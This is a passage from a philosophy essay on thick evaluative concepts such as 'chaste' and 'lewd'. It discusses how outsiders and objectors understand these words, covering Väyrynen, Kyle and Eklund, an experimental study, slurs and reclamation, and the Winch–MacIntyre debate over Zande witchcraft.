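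Hart used the rule against vehicles in the park to argue that every rule has clear cases, such as cars, and unclear ones, such as roller skates. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied in 1958 by asking about a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but one has to know what the rule is for to say whether it covers the truck. An observer who has only ever seen drivers stop at red lights would have similar trouble on the day a light stuck on red, because drivers who know that the light is there to let people take turns will wait for a while and then creep across.

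So the contrast between rules and thick concepts is partly one of degree, but people also deal with the hard cases differently. If a court decides that the memorial is allowed, the decision becomes part of the law, and a detached speaker can learn it as she learned the rule. No one can settle by decision what "chaste" covers. Hart described an imaginary society with no courts or legislature, whose members share certain rules as we share rules of etiquette. If they are unsure what a rule covers, they have no text or official to settle the matter. The same is true of thick concepts, even in societies that have judges. The preacher can argue that a neglectful husband is unchaste, but the townspeople may disagree.

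The school's rule against writing to married people shows the difference within one town. Ruth could state the rule correctly on the day she arrived because it was pinned up in the hall. A pupil who sends a married teacher a note of condolence has broken it, but nobody thinks he has been unchaste. An older girl who writes nothing, but every Sunday leaves a book of love poems on a married man's wall with one page turned down, has kept it. Ruth can see that the townspeople will call this girl unchaste, and tell her so from their point of view, only if she knows what they think the rule is meant to protect.

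## What does someone understand who rejects a word like "lewd" or a slur?

Ruth came to the town as an adult and had to learn how people there use "chaste". Nora, also invented, grew up there. As a child she called people lewd when her mother did, and she was usually right. At nineteen she decided that there is nothing bad about sexual display. She has not used the word in earnest since, though nobody in the town thinks she has forgotten what it means.

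Oscar Wilde took the same attitude to the word "blasphemous" when a lawyer questioned him in court about a short story. He was willing to call the story disgusting and horrible, but not blasphemous. "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine," he said (Väyrynen 2009, *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*).

For Väyrynen, a thick concept is objectionable if the evaluation that goes with it doesn't mark any real difference in value. Nora thinks this about "lewd". Her objection differs from that of someone who calls puppies cute but minds when a man calls a grown woman cute, since that person objects only to applying the word too widely. People could object to almost any thick concept in Nora's way. An atheist may reject "sinful", and some fundamentalists may reject "tolerant" as a term of praise. Whether they are right to do so is a question about values, not about what the words mean.

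### From "rude" to "lewd"

Foot argued in 1958 that some facts commit us to evaluations. Suppose a man causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Foot thought it would be inconsistent to accept this and deny that he was rude. But to call him rude is to condemn him, so anyone who accepts the fact about the offence seems committed to condemning him. Foot was arguing against philosophers like Hare, who held that no evaluation follows from facts alone.

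One might wonder whether "lack of respect" is a plain fact, since it could mean a lack of the respect that somebody deserves. But there is a reply to Foot that works even if it is. Nora can build a parallel argument about a dance at the town carnival:

1. The dance was an overt sexual display.
2. So it was lewd.
3. So it was bad in a certain way.

If each step follows from the one before, anyone who admits that the dance was a sexual display has to admit that it was bad. Nora admits the first and denies the second without seeming to contradict herself, so something must be wrong with the argument, and presumably with Foot's too. Hare replied to Foot in this way in 1963, with a slur as his example. By her reasoning, he said, anyone who admits that a man comes from Germany would have to share the contempt expressed by an insulting word for Germans. Later philosophers prefer examples like "lewd",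 because slurs and thick words may express evaluations differently.

The reply leaves open which step fails. Foot's remark about the person who won't say of prunes what she has said of dried plums helps to defend the first step, because the dance can have been lewd even though Nora refuses to call it that. The remark doesn't help with the second step, because someone who gives in and says "prunes" concedes nothing she wanted to dispute, whereas if Nora gave in and said "lewd", everyone would think she had conceded that the dance was bad.

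### What Nora could tell her brother

Nora's brother missed the carnival and asks her whether the dance was lewd. She could say no, reasoning that "lewd" means, among other things, bad for being a sexual display, and that nothing is bad for that. On this view nothing is lewd, just as nobody is a witch. But people who reject thick words don't usually talk like this. Väyrynen observes that people who reject "chaste" are unwilling to say "No one is chaste". He adds that more is wrong with using such a word than with using an empty one like "phlogiston" or "Bigfoot".

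This answer would also be a problem for Williams. If "unchaste" means, in part, bad because of a lack of sexual restraint, and nothing is bad for that reason, then the townswoman's judgement about the widow was false, however carefully she made it, so she can't have known it.

Nora could instead decide that the dance was lewd but that she shouldn't say so, because her brother would think she was condemning it. On this view things can be lewd without being bad, and the second step of the argument fails. Or she could say "lewd" in a mocking voice, to show that she means only the sort of thing their mother complains about. That was Hare's solution, and it doesn't settle whether the dance was lewd in the ordinary sense.

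She might also refuse to answer, as Wilde did. Väyrynen notes that many people are comfortable calling abstinence from extramarital sex neither chaste nor unchaste, if they can add that it is in no way good for the reason "chaste" suggests. The question "Is the king of France bald?" seems to go wrong in a similar way, because it assumes that France has a king. If "Was it lewd?" assumes that sexual display can be bad, then neither yes nor no is a suitable answer for Nora.

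Whichever answer she chooses, she has to know what her brother would take her to mean by the word. Philosophers who disagree about the right answer disagree about what exactly she knows, but hardly anyone suggests that she doesn't understand the question.

### Condemnation in the background

Väyrynen (2013) defends a view on which "lewd" does not mean anything bad, although people regularly convey that things are bad by using it. He relies partly on what people like Nora avoid saying. They obviously won't say "Madonna's show is lewd". But they are also reluctant to say any of the following:

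- Madonna's show isn't lewd.
- Is Madonna's show lewd?
- Madonna's show might be lewd.
- If Madonna's show is lewd, the tabloid press will go nuts.

None of these sentences implies that the show is lewd. If condemnation were part of the word's meaning, "isn't lewd" would reject the condemnation too, and Nora should be glad to say it. She isn't, because people would take her to mean that the show stayed within certain limits, and she thinks nobody should set those limits.

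Väyrynen's earlier paper makes a similar point about an unmarried couple, Brad and Janet. One person denies that they are chaste because they often have sex. Another denies it because they abstain but would like to have sex. The first is correcting a mistake about the couple, and the second has a stricter idea of what chastity requires. Someone who rejects the concept has no stake in either argument. She can still say that the couple aren't chaste *because* there is nothing good about what people call chastity, but then she is using "not" to reject the word. People do the same when they say "He's not rich, he's filthy rich" without denying that he is rich.

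The other evidence is that objectors can sometimes set the evaluation aside. Nora could say that whether or not the show was lewd, there is nothing bad about explicit sexual display. It would be much odder to say that whether or not a man is a bachelor, he is married. In another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Matti Eklund, someone says that the carnival was a lot of fun but wasn't lewd, and hopes it will be lewd next year.

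Väyrynen thinks that when people call a show lewd, their main point is usually that it is the sort of thing the word covers, and the condemnation is in the background. Everyone knows that people who use the word mostly disapprove of such things, so hearers assume that the speaker does too. Nora can't prevent this just by meaning something else, because what they assume depends on how other people use the word. Whether she condemns such things becomes the topic only if somebody brings it up. This also explains why Ruth's friend would have heard a reproach if Ruth had simply said that the widow was unchaste.

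If Väyrynen is right, Nora and her mother can mean the same thing by "lewd" and agree that the dance was lewd, while disagreeing about whether there is anything bad about such dances. He also thinks someone can conclude that she has been misjudging people for years without losing the concept she judged them by, and he sees no obstacle in principle to her predicting how others will apply it. On this view the townswoman can know that the widow is unchaste, but Ruth can know it too, because the disapproval isn't part of what the townswoman knows. Williams wanted to credit insiders with knowledge that was itself ethical, but neither Väyrynen's view nor the view that the townswoman's judgement is false allows that.

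### Two evaluations in one word

The evidence from negation and questions may show less than Väyrynen thinks. Kyle, in *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty*, compares "lewd" with "stop". "Anna stopped smoking", "Anna didn't stop smoking" and "Did Anna stop smoking?" all suggest that Anna used to smoke. But "stop" means more than that, since the first sentence also states that she no longer smokes, and the second denies it. Similarly, "lewd" might have one evaluation in its meaning and another in the background.

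Eklund (2014), in *Thickness and Evaluation*, explains what the two evaluations could be. The word itself might evaluate a thing as bad, while a person who uses it without reservation also conveys that she approves of evaluating things this way. Nora's reluctance to say "isn't lewd" would then come only from not wanting to convey that approval, and the negative evaluation could still be part of the word's meaning.

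Väyrynen objects that one evaluation is simpler than two. Eklund replies with the case of an antimoralist, who thinks that good and bad are themselves corrupt notions and that we should replace them with something out of Nietzsche. She won't say that giving to charity is good or that it isn't, or even ask whether it is. If Väyrynen's argument shows that "lewd" is not evaluative in meaning, it seems to show the same about "good", which few philosophers would accept. And if we need two evaluations to explain "good", it is not extravagant to use two for "lewd". Eklund admits that many people will find the antimoralist confused in a way that Nora is not. Perhaps the antimoralist ought to say that the things Nietzsche admired are the good ones and that everybody else is wrong about goodness. But unless someone gives an argument for treating the two cases differently, Eklund's reply seems to me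 a serious problem for Väyrynen's argument.

Kyle has also offered more ordinary explanations of what objectors avoid. When someone says that a friend isn't happy, we usually take her to mean that he is unhappy. "Isolde isn't chaste" may likewise suggest that Isolde is unchaste, a judgement objectors also don't want to make. People who ask whether Isolde is chaste, or say that she might be, suggest that she really could be. An objector who thinks nobody is chaste won't want to suggest that either. Väyrynen can answer that Kyle needs two explanations, while his own account needs only one.

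In *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, Kyle (2013) argues that the evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning, mainly because speakers can't take it back, as they can take back something they merely suggest. Kyle points out that "Nancy is generous; in fact, she's not good in any way" sounds bizarre, nearly as bizarre as saying that Jack is a bachelor and is not unmarried. Kyle concludes that "generous" means, in part, good in a way.

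An obvious difficulty is that Ebenezer Scrooge could say this about Nancy and make perfect sense. Kyle answers that what counts as "a way" depends on the conversation. If a traveller in Ithaca asks whether there is a way to get to New Haven, a clerk at a gas station may truthfully say yes, while a clerk at the bus station, thinking only of buses, may truthfully say no. Similarly, someone who says that a lewd show isn't bad in any way may be leaving out the particular way of being bad that only the word "lewd" can express. But Nora isn't leaving anything out, because the way of being bad that she most wants to deny is the one her mother has in mind.

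Kirchin, who devotes a chapter of *Thick Evaluation* to criticizing Väyrynen's view, thinks a concept can be evaluative even if people sometimes use it without taking a stance for or against anything. His examples include "macabre" and "grotesque". He also thinks the same concept can convey approval on one occasion and disapproval on another. So on his view, the person who hopes for a lewder carnival does not show that "lewd" has no evaluation in its meaning. But this makes it harder to say what Nora is rejecting, because if "lewd" can be praise, she could start using it that way.

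### Asking ordinary speakers

These arguments depend on which sentences sound odd, and philosophers don't always agree about that. Väyrynen finds it acceptable to say that whether or not the show is lewd, it isn't bad, while Kyle thinks this sounds wrong. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, asked a large number of people about a simpler kind of sentence.

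The researchers recruited 868 English speakers online and analysed the answers of 779, after excluding 89 who failed a training round on what it means to contradict oneself. Participants read sentences in which a speaker says something and then takes part of it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". They rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 for "definitely not" to 9 for "definitely yes".

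Willemsen and Reuter tested six negative thick words, including "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, including "honest" and "generous". For comparison, other participants read sentences in which the speaker took back something she had only suggested, or something that was part of the meaning of her words.

| What the speaker takes back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the occasion ("This chocolate is good value", but she isn't saying that they should buy it) | 2.70 |
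| A suggestion that the words usually carry ("Zoe ate some of the cookies", but she isn't saying that Zoe left any) | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, about behaviour | 7.29 |
| Part of the meaning ("This is a couch", but she isn't saying that it is a piece of furniture) | 7.33 |

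The thick words scored much closer to "couch" than to the cookies example. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favour the view that the evaluation is part of the words' meaning. They do not consider the results decisive, because the average for thick words was still reliably lower than for words like "couch".

Willemsen and Reuter had also predicted a difference between positive and negative words, and they found it in all six pairs. "Cruel" had an average rating of 8.05 when it described behaviour, almost the same as "couch". "Honest" averaged 5.12, close to the middle of the scale. Perhaps people can easily think of someone who is too honest, but not of someone whose cruelty was a good thing. Willemsen and Reuter are not sure about this explanation, because the difference also appeared when the words described people's characters. It is harder to deny that honesty is a good trait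 than to think of an honest remark that went wrong.

Their other suggestion is that people judge speakers more strictly when a reputation is at stake. If Sally calls Amy rude and then claims to have said nothing negative, participants may give her a high contradiction rating partly because they think she has behaved badly. The ratings would then measure something besides contradiction. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, argue from a later experiment that positive words have two uses. People can call someone friendly to praise him, or use the word in a deflated way and convincingly claim they meant to stay neutral.

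The 2021 experiment counts against the view that "rude" suggests disapproval only in the way that "some" suggests "not all". Willemsen and Reuter attribute this view to Väyrynen, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks speakers can't directly take the evaluation back. He and Kyle both expect "Isolde is chaste, but by that I'm not saying that she's good in any way" to sound bad. They differ over less direct sentences, such as those beginning with "whether or not", which the experiment didn't include.

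We also can't learn much about Nora from this study. Willemsen and Reuter deliberately left out words connected with religion and sexual morality, since not everyone shares the evaluations that go with them. Their participants presumably thought that rudeness and cruelty are bad. It would be useful to test whether people who use "lewd" and "chaste" in earnest and people who refuse to use them find the same statements contradictory.

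### Knowing whom a slur is for

Most people know several slurs that they would never use. They know which group a slur targets, that it expresses contempt, and roughly how much worse it is than other insults. Few people would say that a bigot understands the word better. So it seems that someone can fully understand a word while finding the evaluation it expresses disgusting.

Slurs also behave like "lewd" in Väyrynen's tests. If a fan uses an ethnic slur to deny that it applies to the members of a football team, he insults them nearly as much as if he had said it does. Cepollaro's *Slurs and Thick Terms* therefore gives a single account of both kinds of word, in which people who use them presuppose an evaluation.

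But a slur is easy to use competently, for a reason that may not hold for thick words. The targeted group usually has a neutral name, so anyone who knows that a word is an insult for Germans can apply it by finding out who is German. Even Victor, who made no attempt to understand why the villagers minded cruelty, could do this without imagining the contempt or knowing what started it. The task is a little harder when bigots exempt the people they like, and say that their German neighbour isn't really one of *them*. To predict those exemptions, Victor would need some idea of what the bigots despise.

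No such easy method works for "lewd", because not every overt sexual display counts as lewd. Nora's town has a fountain with a naked nymph in a revealing pose, and nobody has ever called it lewd. When a bar put a photograph of a model in the same pose on its door, people called it lewd within the hour. Nora could have predicted this. She once saw such things the way her mother does, and she remembers how. Someone who knew only that "lewd" is a disapproving word for sexual display would probably have expected complaints about both or neither.

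Slurs show that people can understand an evaluative word without endorsing the evaluation, but they don't show how someone could learn a thick word without understanding what its users care about. Väyrynen's view doesn't show this either. He uses "signals dedication to not being sexually provocative" as a stand-in for what "chaste" means apart from praise, but he says he isn't assuming that the phrase covers the same cases as "chaste".

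Eklund points out that Väyrynen's view is compatible with an even stronger claim about insiders. Perhaps only people with a certain outlook on sex can pick out lewdness for themselves, and everyone else talks about it by borrowing the word from them, just as someone who overhears the name "Bob" can talk about Bob without being able to recognize him. Nora doesn't need to borrow the word, but her grandchildren might. If they grow up in a city where people use "lewd" only as a joke, they will probably know that it is an old-fashioned reproach about sex, and they may reject it as firmly as she does. But they would have no idea why the nymph was all right and the photograph wasn't. Ruth, who learned all her words in the town as a foreigner, would do better.

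Slurs are also harder to mention safely. Ruth can tell her friend what the townspeople call chaste without seeming to praise anyone. A reporter who quotes a slur may still hurt readers, so many newspapers print only the first letter. Raz described a detached way of speaking, in which a speaker applies a standard she doesn't accept, but this is hardly possible with slurs. If a man used a bigot's slur to help the bigot identify someone, the targeted group would not excuse him just because he was speaking from the bigot's point of view.

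### Taking the word back

Nora and Wilde reject a word by refusing to use it. People insulted by a word sometimes call themselves by it instead. In 1906 a British newspaper coined "suffragette" to belittle women campaigning for the vote, and the women adopted it as their name.

A more recent case involves "slut", a word much like "lewd". In 2011 a police officer in Toronto told students that women should avoid dressing like "sluts" if they didn't want men to attack them. Women answered with a march that they called SlutWalk, and people in other cities soon copied it. Many marchers wore jeans and ordinary coats, so they weren't claiming to fit the officer's description. They meant that no woman deserves to be attacked for how she dresses. To understand the name, onlookers had to know what the word normally condemns. Someone who had learned only that it refers to certain women would have found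 the name baffling.

Other women thought the marchers were making a mistake. In an open letter later that year, a group of Black women in the United States wrote that they could not call themselves by that word without confirming what people already believed about them. We would expect this if Väyrynen is right that hearers supply the evaluation from what they know about how others use a word. A speaker's defiance will not change that evaluation unless enough hearers know about it and take her side.

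When a group does succeed, the word may come to cover different people. "Queer" was for a long time an insult for gay men, and anyone who knew which men were gay knew whom it targeted. Activists in the United States took it up as a name for themselves around 1990. Some people now use it for anybody who rejects conventional ideas about sex and gender, which includes people who aren't gay and may not include a gay man who wants to live like his neighbours. Others use it for everyone who isn't heterosexual, and some older men still hear only the insult. To predict whom the first group of speakers will call queer, an outsider can no longer rely on a neutral equivalent. He has to understand what they admire about refusing to conform, as Ruth has to understand what the townspeople admire about the nun.

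An outside observer may understand how a word is used and still not be free to say it. Members of a group often use a reclaimed slur affectionately among themselves but object when anyone else uses it, even a friend who shares all their opinions. These words work like "Weeds" at Williams's imaginary school, a name that only members of the school may use. The friend shares the group's concerns and avoids the slur because they have asked him to.

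## Can a society be understood by standards it does not share?

Ruth thinks the townspeople are inconsistent because they condemn the widow as unchaste for her letters but excuse the mayor for similar ones. Suppose she tells them so, and they agree that the letters are much alike but still excuse the mayor. They may be illogical, or Ruth may not have quite understood "unchaste", in which case the inconsistency is only in her version of the word. In the 1960s Peter Winch and Alasdair MacIntyre, two philosophers then working in Britain, argued about this kind of choice, though their main example was witchcraft.

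### The poison oracle and the witch's relatives

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent about twenty months among the Azande, who live on the divide between the Nile and the Congo, and described them in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande blamed witches for most misfortunes. A Zande met witchcraft so often that he expected it, and when it spoiled his hunting he was annoyed rather than awestruck.

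Believing in witchcraft did not stop the Azande from recognizing ordinary causes. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, gives the example of a granary that falls on a man after termites have eaten its supports. The Azande knew about the termites, and knew that the granary would have fallen anyway. They blamed witchcraft for its falling while that particular man was under it. They called a hunter incompetent if he failed through inexperience, and they did not accept witchcraft as an excuse for adultery or lying.

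A man who wanted to know who was harming him could consult the poison oracle. The operator gave poison to a chicken and told the poison to kill the bird if, say, a certain neighbour was responsible. Then he gave poison to another chicken and told the poison to spare the bird if the neighbour was responsible. The answer counted only if one bird died and the other lived. When both died or both lived, people said that somebody had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, or that witchcraft had interfered with the test.

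Evans-Pritchard is about as close as a real person comes to Williams's observer. He was sure that witches did not exist, but he used the oracle himself. Dennis and Rooke, in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, quote his remark that he kept a supply of poison for his household and neighbours to use in the oracle, and found this as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew.

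The Azande also told him that witchcraft was a substance in the body, which a post-mortem could reveal. A man who had it passed it to all his sons, and a woman passed it to all her daughters. To an outsider this seems to have an awkward consequence:

1. A male witch got his witchcraft from his father and passes it to all his sons.
2. All the men of a clan descend from one ancestor through the male line.
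3. So if one man in a clan is a witch, every man in it is a witch.

Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande could follow the argument that one witch makes his whole clan witches, since witchcraft passes from father to son, but they did not accept its conclusion. They suspected only a witch's close relatives on his father's side. If they had accepted the conclusion, they would presumably have had to call nearly everybody a witch, and the word would no longer have distinguished anyone. He thought they did not feel the contradiction because they had no theoretical interest in the subject. They asked the oracle whether a man was making a certain person ill at the moment, not whether he was a witch, so they never needed to settle how far witchcraft had spread through his clan.

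### What Winch objected to

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch argued that standards of logic belong to particular ways of living. Dennis and Rooke give two of his examples. A scientist acts illogically if he refuses to accept the result of a properly conducted experiment, and a Christian acts illogically if he thinks he can pit his own strength against God's. But Winch thought it made no sense to call science or religion as a whole logical or illogical, because the standards for using those words come from within such practices.

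In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), Winch discussed Evans-Pritchard's account of the Azande. Evans-Pritchard had defended their intelligence and said that they reasoned logically, but he also held that scientific ideas agree with reality and ideas about witchcraft do not. Winch objected to his use of "reality". Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, explains the objection by pointing out that people mean different things when they ask whether something is real. Someone who asks whether a banknote is real wants to know whether it is forged, and someone who asks about a leg wants to know whether it is artificial. There are ways to check both. The Azande can also check whether someone is really bewitched or only seems to be, by consulting the oracle. To say that science alone agrees with reality, Evans-Pritchard would need a notion of reality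 that did not already come from science, and Winch thought he had none.

According to *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog *Language Goes On Holiday*, Winch objected to how Evans-Pritchard understood his disagreement with the Azande about witches, rather than simply to an Englishman telling them that there were no witches.

Winch made a similar complaint about the witch's relatives. Wittgenstein had imagined a game that the first player can always win by a simple trick. People enjoy playing it until somebody points out the trick, and then it is no longer a game. Winch observed that the Azande, by contrast, went on as before when Evans-Pritchard pointed out the contradiction. This suggested to Winch that their beliefs had never been a theory of who was a witch, and that the European had misunderstood them by pressing their beliefs to a conclusion they had no use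 for.

Roy Sorensen, in *Zande Sorites* (2014), has a simpler explanation of the Azande's indifference. He compares the argument about relatives with the ancient puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so apparently one could take away nearly every grain and still have a heap. People who hear this accept each step, reject the conclusion and go on using the word "heap". The Azande treated the step from father to son in the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because "heap" is a vague word and "son" is not. But it makes the Azande look much like everyone else, which weakens the argument that they must have had a different logic. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) attributes that argument to relativists.

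Evans-Pritchard himself wrote in 1935 that arguing against the belief in witchcraft was useless because the belief was intellectually "perfectly coherent." So he and Winch were closer than their dispute suggests, at least about whether the Azande could think coherently.

Winch is less convincing about the purpose of Zande magic, which he compared with prayer. A Christian who prays for a good harvest may be accepting that the harvest is not in his power, and Winch thought that Zande rites also expressed an attitude to the uncertainty of life. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) questions whether the Azande had such spiritual attitudes, and the man who is annoyed about his hunting does not sound like someone at prayer. H. O. Mounce, in a 1973 reply with the same title as Winch's paper, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, argues that Winch shows only that magic may have its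 own concept of reality, not that it has one. To find out, one would have to look at what the Azande did, and some of it looks like an ordinary attempt to get results.

### Why Winch was not a relativist

Critics have often taken Winch to mean that each society has its own truth, which outsiders can neither understand nor criticize. Sharrock argues that this can't be right. Winch, who had never lived with the Azande, was correcting Evans-Pritchard, an anthropologist who had, and he relied on Evans-Pritchard's descriptions for every fact. Winch could not have done this if he thought outsiders were unable to understand another society. He thought Evans-Pritchard was misled by a mistaken idea about Europe, that science there decides every question about what is real.

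Winch did not think that witches were real for the Azande. He begins his paper by saying that they hold beliefs "we cannot possibly share". Sharrock adds that calling a belief "true for them" tells us nothing new, because to believe something is already to take it as true. To ask whether their belief is true is just to ask whether there are witches, which for us is not a serious question.

Winch also accepted that any society we could call rational must care about consistency in some form, but this doesn't determine what counts as consistent in a particular place. Ruth can be confident that the townspeople try to treat like cases alike. She still has to find out whether they see a mayor's letter as like a widow's. If they think a mayor writes to everybody, while a widow who writes tenderly to one man has singled him out, they are being consistent, and she has learned something about how they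 use "unchaste".

Winch thought that outsiders come to understand another society's concepts by extending their own. Europeans have no category like Zande magic, and *Synopsis of Winch* quotes his view that the "onus is on us" to make room for it, instead of applying our own division between science and non-science. He suggested looking for the point of puzzling customs in how people deal with birth, death and sexual relations, since every known society has to deal with these. This advice would help someone studying chastity, but only by telling her where to start.

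Some people will still fail to master another community's concepts. In "Can We Understand Ourselves?" (1997), Winch regretted making the problem look mainly about foreign cultures. A historian might feel more at home with medieval alchemy than with modern football. In a discussion printed with that essay, Sharrock says that he can talk as religious people do about meeting again after death, but the words mean nothing when he says them. He and a colleague imagined taking a chicken and some poison to the bottom of the garden, and thought they would feel like lunatics. Evans-Pritchard apparently did not feel that way about giving poison to chickens, perhaps partly because his neighbours did it too.

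### What MacIntyre thought an explanation needs

MacIntyre agreed that a social scientist has to begin with people's own understanding of what they do, but he denied that she could stop there. Suppose a village believes that the water in one well is bad. If several families fell ill after drinking it, their illness explains the belief. If nobody ever fell ill, we need another explanation, perhaps that the belief benefits the owner of another well. So an investigator can't explain the belief until she has judged whether the villagers had good reason for it, and MacIntyre thought she could judge this only by her own standards of what is reasonable.

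Winch did not deny that we have to start from our own standards. In Sharrock's account, he thought MacIntyre had treated them as a finished set of rules that could be applied immediately to any practice. New cases can change our idea of what is reasonable, and before judging a practice we have to know what its participants would count as doing it well or badly. Even then, there may be something left to judge, and Winch agreed with MacIntyre that a practice can have rules without having any point.

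MacIntyre's own example was an Aboriginal Australian custom, which he knew from early ethnographers, of carrying a stick or stone that people treated as the owner's soul. An owner who lost it would anoint himself as the dead were anointed. MacIntyre thought one could state the rules for using this idea of a soul and still be unable to make sense of it. Winch replied by asking about a lover who carries a lock of his beloved's hair, loses it, and asks her to forgive him. Few people would find this senseless, though it would be hard to say what harm he had done. The comparison shows that MacIntyre gave up too early, though it does not show what the Aboriginal owner felt. The anthropologist would have made the same mistake if she had stopped when SCHMABOO no longer applied after dark.

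MacIntyre had a stronger argument in a 1967 reply, also called "The Idea of a Social Science". King James VI of Scotland believed in witches, and so did the Azande. A modern sceptic says there are no witches. If the sceptic is not denying what the king asserted, we have mistranslated the king. So anyone who can translate the belief must be able to deny it. Winch can accept this, since he thought we could not share the belief. But he can't easily reconcile it with the suggestion that "real" is used so differently in consulting oracles and in laboratory work that the Azande and the sceptic are not contradicting each other.

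### Diamond on criticism from outside

The American philosopher Cora Diamond has criticized Winch on nearly the same point, although she shares his debt to Wittgenstein. Cahill reports that she thinks Winch had no good reason to assume that genuine conflicts between systems of thought are unintelligible, because the conflict itself may provide terms of argument that the systems did not already contain. Diamond's *Criticising from “Outside”* (2013) is about whether we may call something an error when it counts as knowledge in an alien system of belief. Wittgenstein's pupil Elizabeth Anscombe thought we may, unlike Winch and the philosopher Ilham Dilman.

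In an invented case, a Zande woman in 1930 has a child with a fever. The oracle names a neighbour as the cause, and a mission clinic offers her medicine. The oracle's rules don't cover when to prefer a clinic, and the clinic's doctor dismisses the oracle, but she can still ask which to trust. She may decide by watching whose children recover, or she may decide that the clinic is good for fevers and useless against a neighbour's hatred. Either way, she is working out what the oracle and the clinic are competing to do, something she had not learned from either.

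One danger is that the stronger side may settle what the conflict is about. The British government had already done this in part. It did not recognize that witchcraft could cause a death, so accused witches no longer faced a penalty. Evans-Pritchard thought a European government could do nothing else. He also thought argument would not persuade Africans to give up the belief while they still lived by the institutions that depended on it. The woman in the example at least has a question of her own that she can pursue without first becoming a European.

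### Witches and unchaste widows

Williams thought that an outsider can reject magic because it makes claims about causes. But Evans-Pritchard described witchcraft as a moral philosophy as well as a theory of causation. The Azande told him that hatred, jealousy, envy and greed come first and witchcraft follows. A sick man asked the oracle only about people he was on bad terms with, and anyone who wanted to avoid suspicion had to avoid showing ill will. Someone the oracle named would usually say he was sorry and had not known, and blow water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill.

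An outsider can therefore think that the accused man had nothing to do with the illness and still see why he ought to make peace with the patient. If Victor kept a record of accusations, he might notice that they followed quarrels, but he would not see that people were also being told to get on with their neighbours.

MacIntyre's argument about King James works for claims about causes. The king believed in witches, so if there are none, he was wrong. Ruth can't refute the townswoman this way, because saying that nobody is unchaste would mislead people, just as Nora would mislead them by saying that the dance wasn't lewd. Ruth and the townswoman disagree about how to live, and Ruth can translate the townswoman perfectly well without finding any false statement to deny.

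Winch's position seems easier to defend for ethical words than for the witches he wrote about, because an experiment can bear on whether a neighbour made a child ill but not on whether keeping faith in one's letters matters. But the two kinds of claim are often mixed. If the townspeople believed that an unchaste widow brought disease to the cattle, Ruth could reject this just as she would reject the witch under the granary. If they stopped fearing for their cows, some of them might stop caring about the letters and others might not. Only then would she know which of them had an ethical objection.

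### When a practice has lost its point

Insiders may also be unable to see the point of their own word. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre gave the example of the Polynesian taboo. Captain Cook's sailors found that the islanders had relaxed sexual habits but strictly forbade men and women to eat together. When the sailors asked why, the islanders said it was taboo but could explain very little more. MacIntyre suggested that the islanders did not really understand the word themselves. Following earlier anthropologists, he thought such rules begin within a set of beliefs that makes sense of them, and may survive as bare prohibitions after people forget the beliefs. As evidence, he noted that King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819 with ease and, MacIntyre thought, without social consequences.

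MacIntyre's evidence that Polynesians no longer understood their own taboos is weaker than he made it sound. Sailors who barely speak a language are bad at getting explanations in it, and many people who understand a rule can't explain it to a stranger. The abolition of the taboos in Hawaii also met resistance from the king's cousin Kekuaokalani, who took up arms to defend the old rules and died in battle in December 1819. Powerful women at court had pressed the king to eat with them, so they at least understood how the rule against it affected them.

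Even so, what MacIntyre described can clearly happen, and it affects what an observer can understand. Suppose that in a hundred years the people of Ruth's town still call it unchaste to write to a married man, even to send a business letter or a note of condolence, but nobody remembers vows or cares about betrayal. A new observer who looked for the word's evaluative point would find none to imagine. Victor, with his list of past verdicts, would understand the word as well as anyone in the town. A historian might understand more, since she could explain what the rule had once protected. Williams, too, wanted philosophy to consider the history of people's concepts. Queloz and Krishnan describe him as seeking a kind of Wittgensteinianism that uses sociohistorical terms and accepts genuine explanations.

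MacIntyre also claimed that modern Europeans use "ought" and "wrong" much as the islanders used "taboo", as remnants of a lost outlook. If he is right, an outsider might see this more easily than the Europeans do, since she would not already feel bound by the words.

### A second first language

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that standards of reasoning belong to traditions, each with its own history, and that nobody can stand outside all of them. He no longer wrote as if one could judge other societies simply by one's own standards. He thought that to understand a rival tradition, a person has to learn its language as a "second first language", as a child would, by living with its speakers and doing what they do rather than by matching their words with words she already knows.

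Someone who has learned two communities' languages can discover that parts of one can't be translated into the other. MacIntyre's example was a town in the north of Ireland. Its Irish name, Doire Columcille, means St Columba's oak grove, and Catholics who used it were identifying a community that went back to the saint. English-speaking Protestants called the town Londonderry, after the London merchants who had paid for a settlement there in the seventeenth century. Both names refer to the same place, but anyone who uses one in earnest takes a view about whose town it is. A speaker of both languages can explain this at length but can't find an English word that conveys what the Irish name did.

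MacIntyre's example of a bilingual speaker answers the suspicion, which Davidson's argument encourages, that we could have no reason to regard something as a language if we couldn't translate it. The speaker understands a name in each language because she learned to use both, and she can tell that neither name can replace the other only because she understands them. MacIntyre also thought she might find that one tradition could solve a problem that had defeated the other, by standards the defeated side itself accepted. People can then have good reason to change their minds without a neutral judge. He admitted that learning to see one's own tradition from a rival's point of view takes a rare gift of empathy.

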